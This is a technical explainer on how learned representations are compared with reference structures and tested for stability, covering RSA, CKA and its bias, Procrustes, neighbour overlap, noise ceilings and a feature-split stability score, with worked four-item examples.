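# Stability of learned representations under perturbation and their match with reference structures

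## What the two properties are

A learned representation is the set of numbers that a trained model, usually a neural network, produces from an input such as a sentence, a photograph or a measurement of a living cell. The model learns how to produce these numbers from data, and nobody decides in advance what each one should mean. Researchers therefore study their geometry, treating each input as a point in space and asking which points lie close together. Anyone who relies on this geometry wants it to match some structure outside the representation, such as people's judgements of which things are alike, and to remain stable under changes such as retraining the model or losing some of the numbers.

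Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured the agreement between representations and reference structures for decades. The phrase "geometric stability" is much newer and comes from Prashant Raju's single-author preprint, *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026). In the first version, from January 2026, Raju claimed that stability and similarity to a reference are uncorrelated across 2,463 combinations of model and data. The version current on 1 October 2026 no longer treats that pooled correlation as evidence that the two are distinct, and relies on narrower arguments. Whether the two properties are related is therefore an open question, and the answer depends largely on how each is defined.

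### From items to points

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to one item. EmbeddingGemma 2, a Google model from October 2026, assigns 768 numbers to any text, image, sound clip or video. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes a sentence. The model cuts the text into word pieces and gives each piece a vector of 512 numbers. It passes these vectors through 24 layers, which update each piece's vector using information from the others. Then it averages them into one vector, converts the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length one. A five-word sentence and a 500-word page both become single points in the same 768-dimensional space.

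Distances among these points count as structure partly because training produced them. Part of EmbeddingGemma 2's training penalises the model when a query lies as close to wrong matches as to the correct one. A search engine built on the model then uses nearness to estimate relevance.

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) gives a more general reason, in the context of brains. If each neuron is one dimension, a pattern of activity is a point, and "it is the geometry of these points that defines the nature of the representation," they write. Two classes of objects can be told apart under many different arrangements of points, so knowing that the information is present tells us rather little about the arrangement. The arrangement matters because whatever reads the code downstream can easily group items that cluster together and ignore their differences.

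The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces it to psychologists such as Roger Shepard, who from the 1960s turned people's similarity judgements into maps on which similar things lie close together. In 1970 Shepard and Chipman compared two sets of relations among the same objects, and most comparisons of representations still work this way.

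### Distances, ranks and coordinates

The example below uses four items to illustrate the definitions. Its numbers come from a proof in the October 2026 version of Raju's preprint. The rows have no names in the preprint, so the names here are only for convenience.

| Item | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| wolf | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
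| oak | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| pine | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

This is a representation matrix, with one row per item and one column per coordinate of the model's vector. A real one might have thousands of rows and 768 columns.

To compare two rows, Raju and many others use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Whatever the lengths of the vectors, the distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For dog and wolf the products are 4, −1, 4 and −1, which sum to 6. Each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 6/10 and the distance is 0.4.

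Doing this for every pair gives the dissimilarity matrix, which papers usually abbreviate as RDM, for representational dissimilarity matrix:

| | dog | wolf | oak | pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| wolf | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| oak | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| pine | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero and the lower half mirrors the upper, so only the upper half is needed. Reading it row by row (dog–wolf, dog–oak, dog–pine, wolf–oak, wolf–pine, oak–pine) gives six numbers: 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6, 0.4. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 such numbers, so a thousand photographs yield 499,500.

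These distances are larger than those found in practice. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) examined the vectors that language models assign to word pieces before any processing. In almost all the models, most pairs had a positive cosine, and so a distance below 1. Cosines near −1, the value for dog and pine, seemed not to occur.

Two dissimilarity matrices often have no common unit; one may hold cosine distances and the other centimetres on a screen. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, avoids this problem by replacing every number with its position in the sorted list and correlating the positions. Tied values share the average of their positions, so the six distances above become 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The result is 1 when both lists have the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when there is no consistent relation. Squaring all six distances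 would not change the result, because squaring keeps their order.

A basis is the set of axes used to express a model's vectors. A rotation changes the axes without moving the points relative to each other. When Raju rotates the first and third axes of the four-item matrix, dog's row changes from (2, 1, 2, 1) to (−0.4, 1, 2.8, 1). The other rows change too, but all six distances between the items stay the same.

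Principal components are the axes of one commonly used rotation. Each is the direction along which the points vary most after the variation along earlier components is removed. In the example, the first principal component separates the animals from the trees and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second separates dog and oak from wolf and pine and accounts for the remaining 20%.

Comparing coordinates can lead to a different conclusion than comparing distances. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, several times on the CIFAR-100 photographs, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Almost none of the variation among images along a given coordinate reappeared in another run; reliability was 0.003 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation or reflection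 that best maps one run onto another (Procrustes analysis). On the other half, reliability per coordinate rose to 0.813. The runs had therefore learned much the same arrangement of points, but along different axes. Someone who compared them coordinate by coordinate without aligning them first would have wrongly concluded that the network learns something new every time.

### Does the geometry match something outside it?

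A reference structure is a set of relations among the represented items, taken from a source outside the representation. Reference alignment is how closely the representation's geometry matches that structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the broader term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They distinguish it from value alignment, the goal of building models that share human values. A model can organise animals exactly as people do and still act against human values.

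References differ in where their distances come from. For human judgements, participants in the experiment in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* arranged pictures of objects in an on-screen arena. The dissimilarity of two pictures was the distance between them, averaged over trials and people. For brain recordings, researchers take the pattern of activity that each picture evokes, across neurons or across the small volumes that a scanner resolves, and compute distances between patterns as they would between rows of a model's matrix. In an expert taxonomy, such as a biologist's tree of species, the distance between two items is the number of steps up to a shared ancestor. Labels are the coarsest reference, since two items either share a label or they don't.

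Another model can also serve as the reference. EmbeddingGemma 2 learned partly by copying a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2. One term in its training loss penalises the squared distance between the two models' vectors for the same input.

In the four-item example, the reference groups dog with wolf and oak with pine, and all four animal-tree pairs are equally different. The representation agrees well with this grouping, since both within-group distances are 0.4 and every cross-group distance is at least 1.6. It also places dog nearer to oak than to pine, a distinction the reference lacks.

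References can disagree with one another, so a good match is always relative to a particular reference. Kriegeskorte and Kievit show two matrices for the same pictures, one from a high-level visual area of the human brain and the other from people's explicit judgements. Both separate animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgement matrix also shows stronger divisions between human and nonhuman and between natural and man-made. A model that reproduced the brain matrix perfectly would therefore miss part of the structure in people's judgements.

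The same goes for commercial uses. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together may not place a question near its correct answer, since the two can share very few words. A help desk using such a model would return other customers' versions of the question instead of the answer.

Muttenthaler and colleagues break any comparison into five choices: the items, the two systems, what to measure in each system, how to turn the measurements into vectors, and which function scores the agreement. The scoring function can be representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two dissimilarity matrices, or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two representations while ignoring rotation and overall scale. Changing any of the five choices can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

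### Does the geometry survive a change?

Stability is how well a representation's geometry is preserved under a stated perturbation. The word "stated" does a lot of work here, because the things one can perturb have little in common:

- The coordinates. An engineer shortens the vectors to save memory, or an analyst looks at only half of a network's units. EmbeddingGemma 2 offers its 768 numbers cut down to 512, 256 or 128.
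- The inputs. Someone rewords the sentence or blurs the photograph.
- The sample of items. A second laboratory uses other photographs. The distances among the old ones don't move, but any summary of the whole arrangement can.
- The training seed. The same recipe runs again from a different random start.
- The weights, meaning the model's internal parameters. Further training changes them, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision.

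In the four-item matrix, the effect of deleting two coordinates depends on which two are deleted. Deleting coordinates 3 and 4 leaves all six distances unchanged. Deleting coordinates 1 and 3 instead puts dog and oak at distance 0 and moves dog and wolf to opposite ends, at distance 2, so the representation no longer matches the animals-and-trees reference. Raju's stability score averages over many random splits of the coordinates for this reason.

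In the January 2026 version of the preprint, Raju defined geometric stability as how reliably a geometry holds under perturbation, such as resampling or a change of context. In the October version, Raju restricts the term to one perturbation, the choice of coordinates, and recommends keeping three questions separate: whether two representations are similar, whether a representation supports a task, and whether its geometry is reproducible across subsets of coordinates. The narrower definition is better to work with because a single verdict of "stable" or "unstable" would be wrong for Li and Ni's networks, in which retraining scrambled the individual coordinates but left most of the arrangement in place.

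### One property without the other

Suppose a shop runs its product search on embeddings whose geometry matches its catalogue, with kettles near toasters and hoses near watering cans. To save memory, an engineer keeps only the first 128 of each embedding's 768 numbers. If the later numbers carried the distinction between kitchen and garden, kettles may now turn up among the hoses. The full embeddings did match the catalogue, but that match was fragile under this perturbation. Schechter Vera and colleagues addressed this problem by applying their training penalties to the shortened vectors as well as the full ones, so that the short versions had to work on their own.

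In the opposite case, a representation is stable but doesn't match the reference. Suppose a photo application sorts portraits by the angle of the head. It gives the same groups after a software update, on a new phone and in poor light, but it doesn't help someone who wants all the pictures of their grandmother. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a similar case in recordings from macaque monkeys. One set of face-selective brain areas groups faces by viewpoint, with different individuals mixed together, while a later area responds to each individual in a similar way across views. The earlier geometry, though not defective, doesn't match a reference that groups faces by individual.

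Both cases matter to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model does by examining its internals. Suppose a researcher reports that a model represents animals separately from plants. If that separation disappears when the model is retrained, the report describes only one training run. Researchers would also have little to report about a pattern that survives retraining but corresponds to nothing anyone can name.

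Some researchers now routinely check the first point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many separate features, on eight layers of the vision-language model PaliGemma 2. The team retrained the autoencoders with a different seed and data order. Corresponding features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between their directions, and only about 72 of the 16,384 features in each layer had their best match in a different position. This suggests that the autoencoders are stable under these changes, but it doesn't test the seed of PaliGemma 2 itself, which stayed the same throughout.

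Even a stable match can mislead about what a model computes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for only about 5%. The distances that RSA compares mostly reflect whatever varies most, so a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the simple feature, and very different from one that computed only the complicated one.

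*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a related conclusion through a mathematical analysis of deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. In these networks, RSA reliably reflects whether two networks compute the same function only when additional constraints force a unique geometry. Without those constraints, networks can compute the same function with very different geometries, and the correlation between their matrices varies unpredictably. So a geometry that is both stable and well matched supports claims about how a model arranges its items. For claims about what the model does with that arrangement, Lampinen and colleagues also want researchers to be able to change the representation and see the model's behaviour change as expected.

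## Measuring the match with a reference structure

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes analysis and nearest-neighbour overlap are common ways to score reference alignment. Each compares a representation and a reference over the same items, in the same order, and returns one number. A taxonomy or a set of human judgements supplies only distances, which are enough for RSA and neighbour overlap. CKA needs a table of dot products and Procrustes analysis needs coordinates, so researchers who have only distances must first convert them, for example by finding coordinates that reproduce the distances as closely as possible.

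### Comparing distances

RSA compares two dissimilarity matrices, A for the representation and B for the reference:

RSA(A, B) = rank correlation of the upper half of A with the upper half of B

For the animals-and-trees reference, let two items in the same group be at distance 1 and two items in different groups at distance 3.

| Pair | Distance in representation | Rank | Distance in reference | Rank |
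|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| dog–oak | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| dog–pine | 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| wolf–oak | 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| wolf–pine | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| oak–pine | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the average rank, 3.5, leaves (−2, 0, 2, 2, 0, −2) for the representation and (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −2) for the reference. The products of matching entries sum to 12, and the squares sum to 16 and 12. The correlation is therefore 12/√(16 × 12), or 0.87. No rearrangement of these reference distances would give a higher correlation, because the reference gives the same rank to four pairs that the representation divides between two ranks. A correlation below 1 therefore doesn't always indicate an error in the representation.

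With four items, 0.87 is also very weak evidence of a match. A permutation test shows this by reassigning the reference's labels among the items in every possible way and recomputing the score each time. Of the 24 relabellings, eight keep dog with wolf and score 0.87, eight pair dog with oak and score 0, and eight pair dog with pine and score −0.87. A third of the relabellings score as high as the true labelling, so p = 1/3. Seventeen items have more than 300 trillion relabellings, so researchers use a random sample of them.

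The test has to shuffle whole items, because moving one item, such as dog, changes three distances at once. Shuffling the six distances as if they were unrelated would ignore this and make the match look almost significant, since only one in 15 such shuffles scores 0.87.

The choice of distance matters too. Correlation distance, a popular alternative to cosine distance, depends on the basis because it first subtracts the average of each row's coordinates. In the four-item matrix, the correlation distance between dog and wolf is 0. After the rotation of the first and third axes described earlier, it is 0.22, although neither animal has moved relative to anything else.

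### Comparing dot products

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Let X be the representation matrix and Y the reference's matrix, with the mean of every column subtracted. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the dot product of every pair of items, and linear CKA is their normalised overlap:

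CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Shifting, rotating or rescaling all the points together does not change it, but stretching them along one axis does. This sensitivity is deliberate. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a measure that ignored every reversible linear transformation would give the same result for any representation with at least as many columns as items. With 768 columns and 500 sentences, such a measure would give good and bad embeddings the same score.

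In the example, the reference structure gives each animal the coordinate 1 and each tree −1. Dog's row is (10, 6, −6, −10) in K and (1, 1, −1, −1) in L, so the products of matching entries sum to 32. The other three rows also give 32, for a total of 128. Dividing 128 by the sizes of both tables, √1,088 and 4, gives a CKA of 0.97.

### Comparing positions and neighbours

Procrustes analysis, which Li and Ni used to match up their training runs, can also serve as a score, based on the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use a version that expresses this mismatch as an angle:

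θ = arccos( max over Q of ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one matrix has fewer columns, we add columns of zeros to make the widths equal. In the example, the best cosine is 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. Cloos and colleagues rescale the angle so that 1 means a perfect match, and the example scores 0.70 on this scale.

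Nearest-neighbour overlap is the most local of the four. For each item it takes the k closest items in the representation and the k closest in the reference, and counts how many appear on both lists. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write it as

overlap = average over items i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

where N(i) and M(i) are the two lists. With n items, chance alone gives k/(n − 1). Dog's nearest neighbour is wolf in both systems, and the other three items agree as well, so for k = 1 the overlap is 1 against a chance level of 1/3.

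| Method | Score in the example | Range | Changes that leave the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with cosine distance | 0.87 | −1 to 1 | rotation; vector lengths; any change that keeps the order of the distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0 to 1 | rotation; overall scale; a shift of all points together |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.70 | 0 to 1 | rotation; overall scale; a shift of all points together |
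| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 | anything that keeps each item's nearest neighbour |

Comparing one representation with one reference has produced four scores between 0.70 and 1.00, so 0.9 on one measure isn't equivalent to 0.9 on another. Cloos and colleagues looked for a general threshold for a "good" score in five sets of neural recordings from monkeys and found none. They tested how high an artificial dataset had to score before a decoder could read the task from it nearly as well as from the real recordings. For a single set of recordings, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. Even with angular Procrustes alone, 0.5 might be a good score for one set of recordings while another required more than 0.8. The measures also disagreed about which trained networks were most similar to the recordings.

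### Few items and many columns

Standard CKA can give a high score to two tables of random numbers when the tables have many more columns than rows. Each item's dot product with itself is then much larger than its dot products with other items, so K and L both have large entries on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises the score.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with N rows and P₁ and P₂ columns. It simplifies to

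CKA ≈ √( P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) · P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) )

One study compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The true similarity is zero in every case, but the expected score given by the formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns grows. It would approach 1 if both matrices were much wider than they were tall.

This is a practical problem in neuroscience, where an hour in a scanner covers few items but produces many measurements. Murphy and colleagues used scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. The primary visual cortex contributed 997 measurement volumes on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere only 112. According to the formula, random data with 997 volumes would score about twice as high against the same network as random data with 112. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for evidence that the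 network resembles early vision more than face processing.

The correction removes the diagonal. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and centres the remaining entries with a slightly different formula:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i + sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

It does the same for L and then computes the normalised overlap as before. The score now ranges from −1 to 1. The score stayed near zero for the random matrices at every width.

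Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with three versions of the brain data: the real data, the real data with the pictures' order shuffled, and random numbers. Shuffling destroys any link between a picture and the response to it, yet standard CKA fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for magnetic recordings of brain activity. Debiased CKA gave zero for the shuffled and random versions, and small positive values for the real scans. It also recovered a pattern known from other methods, in which early visual areas best match early network layers. It found no match for the magnetic recordings even in the correct order, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might change that.

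*No Free Efficiency* (2026) still gives the uncorrected formula as its method for comparing a network's layers. Whether the formula inflates a given result depends on the number of inputs and the width of the layers, so a reader needs both numbers. A shuffled control takes little compute and can reveal the inflation even when a paper doesn't report them.

### Directions with the most variance

Debiasing doesn't change how much weight CKA gives to the leading principal components. Let λᵢ be the sum of squared positions of the items along the i-th component of X, and μⱼ the same for Y. Let uᵢ and wⱼ be the lists of those positions, rescaled to length one. Linear CKA can then take the form

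CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

In the example, λ is 32 for the animal–tree component and 8 for the other. The CKA formula squares these values and adds them in the denominator, giving 1,024 + 64 = 1,088. The second component has 20% of the variance but contributes only 6% of this sum, so CKA is still 32/√1,088, or 0.97, even though the reference lacks that component entirely. The cosine in the Procrustes formula uses the variances without squaring them, so it is lower, at √(32/40), or 0.89.

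Cloos and colleagues began with random noise and adjusted it in small steps to raise its score against the monkey recordings, tracking which components of the recordings it had come to contain. Under every measure, the largest component appeared first. Smaller ones appeared much earlier under angular Procrustes than under CKA, which could be close to its maximum while they were still missing. In one set of recordings, a decoder recovered the task less well from data optimised to a CKA near 1 than from the real recordings. Earlier work had found a similar insensitivity by deleting small components from trained networks.

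Cloos and colleagues also optimised two scores together and found, for one dataset, that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score but not the reverse. This is a good reason to report Procrustes beside CKA. However, a small component might be only noise, and a measure that gives it more weight then lowers a model's score for failing to reproduce noise. Checking directly which components a model captures, as they did, is more informative than either score.

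*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) offers a serious defence of these measures, interpreting several popular ones as the average agreement between linear readouts. For linear CKA, suppose a linear readout is fitted to predict a target z, with one number per item, from X. If the fit penalises large weights heavily, the weights are proportional to Xᵀz and the predictions to XXᵀz, which is Kz. A readout from Y gives predictions proportional to Lz. The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their dot product, zᵀKLz. Its average over targets whose values are uncorrelated from item to item is Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of the CKA formula.

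So if two representations have high CKA, simple readouts from them give similar answers on average over a very broad family of tasks. The weakness is that this average is over targets with uncorrelated values, which assign dog and wolf unrelated numbers, whereas most tasks that people care about give similar items similar answers. Heavily penalised readouts also rely mostly on high-variance directions. This defence of CKA is therefore compatible with the failures that Cloos and colleagues found, where one particular task depended on a small component.

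*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if, once one is known, the other adds no information about the input. This is a sensible test of whether a representation has lost information, but it ignores geometry, so it can't measure reference alignment. Any representation that gives each of the four items a different vector would pass, including one that puts dog next to pine.

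### Moving a few points

CKA can also fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. Davari and colleagues proved this by comparing a representation with an edited copy of itself. In the copy, a fraction ρ of the points stays in place and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the variance effectively occupies. In the four-item example it is 1.47.

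The theorem covers the case where only one point moves. If that point has average length, the expression reduces to √D/(n − 1). Moving pine far enough away from the other three items lowers the example's CKA with its original to 0.40. With 10,000 images and a D of 100, moving a single image could lower CKA to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 stay in place.

A shift like this need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also show that CKA can drop when two separable groups move apart, even though the same linear classifier still divides them with the same margins. They then built a procedure that raises or lowers CKA without substantially changing a network's behaviour.

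Dominant points also occur naturally. Earlier work cited by Davari and colleagues traced high CKA among the late layers of large networks to a few images with similar characteristics. Recomputing the score without the longest centred vectors shows how much it depends on them. Wang and colleagues limit the problem in advance by clipping extreme coordinate values and rescaling every vector to length one. Rank-based RSA is less sensitive to such points, because one item among 10,000 takes part in only one in 5,000 of the distances, and however far it moves, those distances can rise no higher than the top of the ranking.

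### Broad agreement and local mismatch

A good overall score may come entirely from a few broad distinctions. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) encountered this problem in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* and designed their study around it. They collected posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about topics such as personal finance and jokes. They converted the posts into vectors with two sizes of a text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, and represented each community by the average vector of its posts.

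The reference was a table of 14 symptoms, such as sleep disturbance and excessive worry, with a yes or no for each community. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics, separately filled in all 392 cells and agreed on 94% of them (κ = 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The distance between two communities was the share of their combined symptoms that only one of them had. The coding criteria included community descriptions, so the reference isn't wholly independent of the language on the forums, but it didn't come from the embeddings.

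| Communities compared | 0.6B, pretrained | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, pretrained | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| 17 on mental health | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |

The scores for all 28 communities look better but are harder to interpret. Every control community has the same empty symptom profile, so only 136 of the 378 pairs show how symptoms differ between mental-health communities. A reference that recorded only which communities concern mental health correlated at 0.71 with the expert table, so the smaller pretrained model's 0.703 is no better than the score from that distinction alone. Zhu and colleagues rightly treat the 17 mental-health communities as the main test. The pretrained models score lower on it, but those scores reflect actual symptom structure more closely.

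Fine-tuning trained the models to identify each post's community and taught them nothing directly about symptoms, yet it raised the match most among the mental-health communities. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.404 to 0.658 for the smaller pretrained model. They come from resampling posts, so they don't measure how much the match would vary with a different set of communities.

Zhu and colleagues also used partial correlation, which removes the part of an association that a third matrix accounts for, to check whether emotional tone, writing style or topic could explain the match. Controlling for topic lowered the correlations most, to between 0.42 and 0.49. These analyses appear to include all 28 communities, since the unadjusted scores are close to those in the top row. If so, the remaining correlations may still partly reflect the broad split between mental health communities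 and the rest.

A match with an expert hierarchy can also arise simply from how often words appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that records relations such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. They found that how often two words appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with their distance in this hierarchy. From that pattern alone, they derived the geometry a simple word-embedding model should have. Apart from a component that mainly tracks how general a word is, the leading components should separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and later components should separate birds from fish or flowers from trees.

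To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting concept. They took the top k components of the predicted and the actual geometry and measured the overlap between the spaces they span, where 1 is complete overlap. Both word2vec, an older method that learns from which words occur together, and the output word vectors of Google's Gemma 2B language model matched the prediction much better than a baseline with shuffled words. Gemma's match need not mean that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies, because word statistics are enough to produce the pattern. The order of the components is also a problem for CKA. If the broadest splits have the most variance, a model can score well by separating plants from animals even if it confuses birds with fish.

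Wang and colleagues gave 1,024 image captions to the language model Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They compared its internal vectors with a fixed reference, the geometry of the corresponding images in the vision model DINOv2. On debiased CKA, a global measure, vectors averaged over the generated text scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for vectors from the prompt. When they shuffled the captions against the images, the match fell to the level expected of unrelated data. They concluded that generated text gives the better representation, and this also held for neighbour overlap, a local measure.

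The neighbour overlap was only 0.154 with k = 10. On average, about 1.5 of the ten captions closest to a given caption belonged to images among the ten closest to its image. That is about 16 times the chance level, so the correspondence is real, but someone using these vectors to find similar pictures would mostly get different results from DINOv2's. We could not have learned this from the CKA score alone. Because the reference is another model, a better score means more agreement with DINOv2, including where DINOv2 is wrong.

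Local scores need more data than global ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable with about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the sample. Wang and colleagues chose CKA as their main measure partly because neighbour overlap was noisy on their smaller datasets and varies with k, the number of neighbours compared.

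### The noise ceiling

People's judgements and brain recordings contain noise. The same person will put the same two pictures at different distances on different days, so even a model with exactly the right geometry would score below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score such a model could reach.

When a study has several participants, researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound on the highest correlation a model could reach. They get the lower bound by correlating each participant's dissimilarity matrix with the average of everyone else's. They get the upper bound by including the participant in the average, which makes the correlation too high because the participant's data are partly compared with themselves. A model whose score lies between the two bounds matches the group about as well as can be measured with those data. The bounds get closer together as the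 number of participants grows.

With repeated measurements, one can instead split the data in half. Suppose the dissimilarity matrices from the two halves correlate at r = 0.5. The standard formula for the reliability of all the data together, 2r/(1 + r), gives 0.67. If the noise is independent across the halves, the ceiling for a noise-free model is the square root of this, 0.82, because only one side of the comparison is noisy. A model that scores 0.60 has reached 73% of the ceiling. On a noisier dataset with r = 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.58, so a model scoring 0.50 would be closer to its ceiling, at 87%, despite its lower raw score.

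A noise ceiling applies only to the measure and dataset it was computed for, and it doesn't correct the measure's biases. Standard CKA between two halves of a brain recording would be inflated for the same reason as between a brain and a network. The usual calculation also treats every difference between participants as noise. If two groups really organise the items differently, their average may describe neither group, and a model that matched one of them perfectly would get a mediocre score.

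Without a ceiling, a low score is hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues obtained small debiased values from brain scans and suspect that the limited number of pictures was partly responsible. The networks may really differ from the visual cortex, or 720 pictures may be too few to show how similar they are. Expert references have a similar problem. The two annotators in the Reddit study agreed well on individual symptoms, but that agreement doesn't directly give a ceiling for RSA. To estimate one, researchers would have to build a separate distance matrix from each annotator's table and correlate the two.

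## Measuring stability across subsets of coordinates

Neuroscientists split repeated measurements in half to check how reproducible a recording is. Raju applies the same idea to the columns of a representation matrix. The method divides the coordinates into two groups, computes the distances between items separately in each group, and checks whether the two sets of distances rank the pairs of items in the same order. Raju named the score Shesha, after a Hindu deity who represents what remains unchanged in the cosmos, though feature-split stability is a more descriptive name.

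### The calculation

The score needs only a representation matrix, with no labels, reference structure or repeated measurements. In the October 2026 version of the preprint, the procedure has five steps:

1. If there are more than 1,600 items, draw a sample of 1,600, keeping the proportions of any labels.
2. Put the coordinates in random order and cut the list in the middle. If their number is odd, one half gets the extra coordinate.
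3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of items from the first half of the coordinates alone, then do the same for the second half.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 random splits and average the correlations.

As a formula,

S = (1/30) Σₖ rank correlation( D(Aₖ), D(Bₖ) )

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the two halves in split k, and D(Aₖ) is the upper half of the dissimilarity matrix that the coordinates in Aₖ produce. With 1,600 items, each correlation compares two lists of 1,279,200 distances.

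The score is defined as the average over all possible even splits of the coordinates, and 30 random splits only estimate it. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, the number of even splits has 230 digits. A score of 1 means that any half of the coordinates orders the pairs exactly as the other half does, while a score near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

### Four items, three splits

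The four-item matrix has only three even splits, so we can compute its score exactly. Each list of distances below uses the same order as before: dog–wolf, dog–oak, dog–pine, wolf–oak, wolf–pine, oak–pine.

| Split | Distances from the first half | Distances from the second half | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2 | −1/2 |
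| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2, 1.6, 0.4 | 1 |

Coordinates 1 and 3 separate only animals from trees, and coordinates 2 and 4 separate only dog and oak from wolf and pine, so each half of the middle split captures only one distinction. After subtracting the average rank, the two lists of ranks are (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1). The products of matching entries sum to −6, and the squares in each list sum to 12, so the correlation is −6/12, or −1/2. The average over the three splits is (1 − 1/2 + 1)/3, or 1/2.

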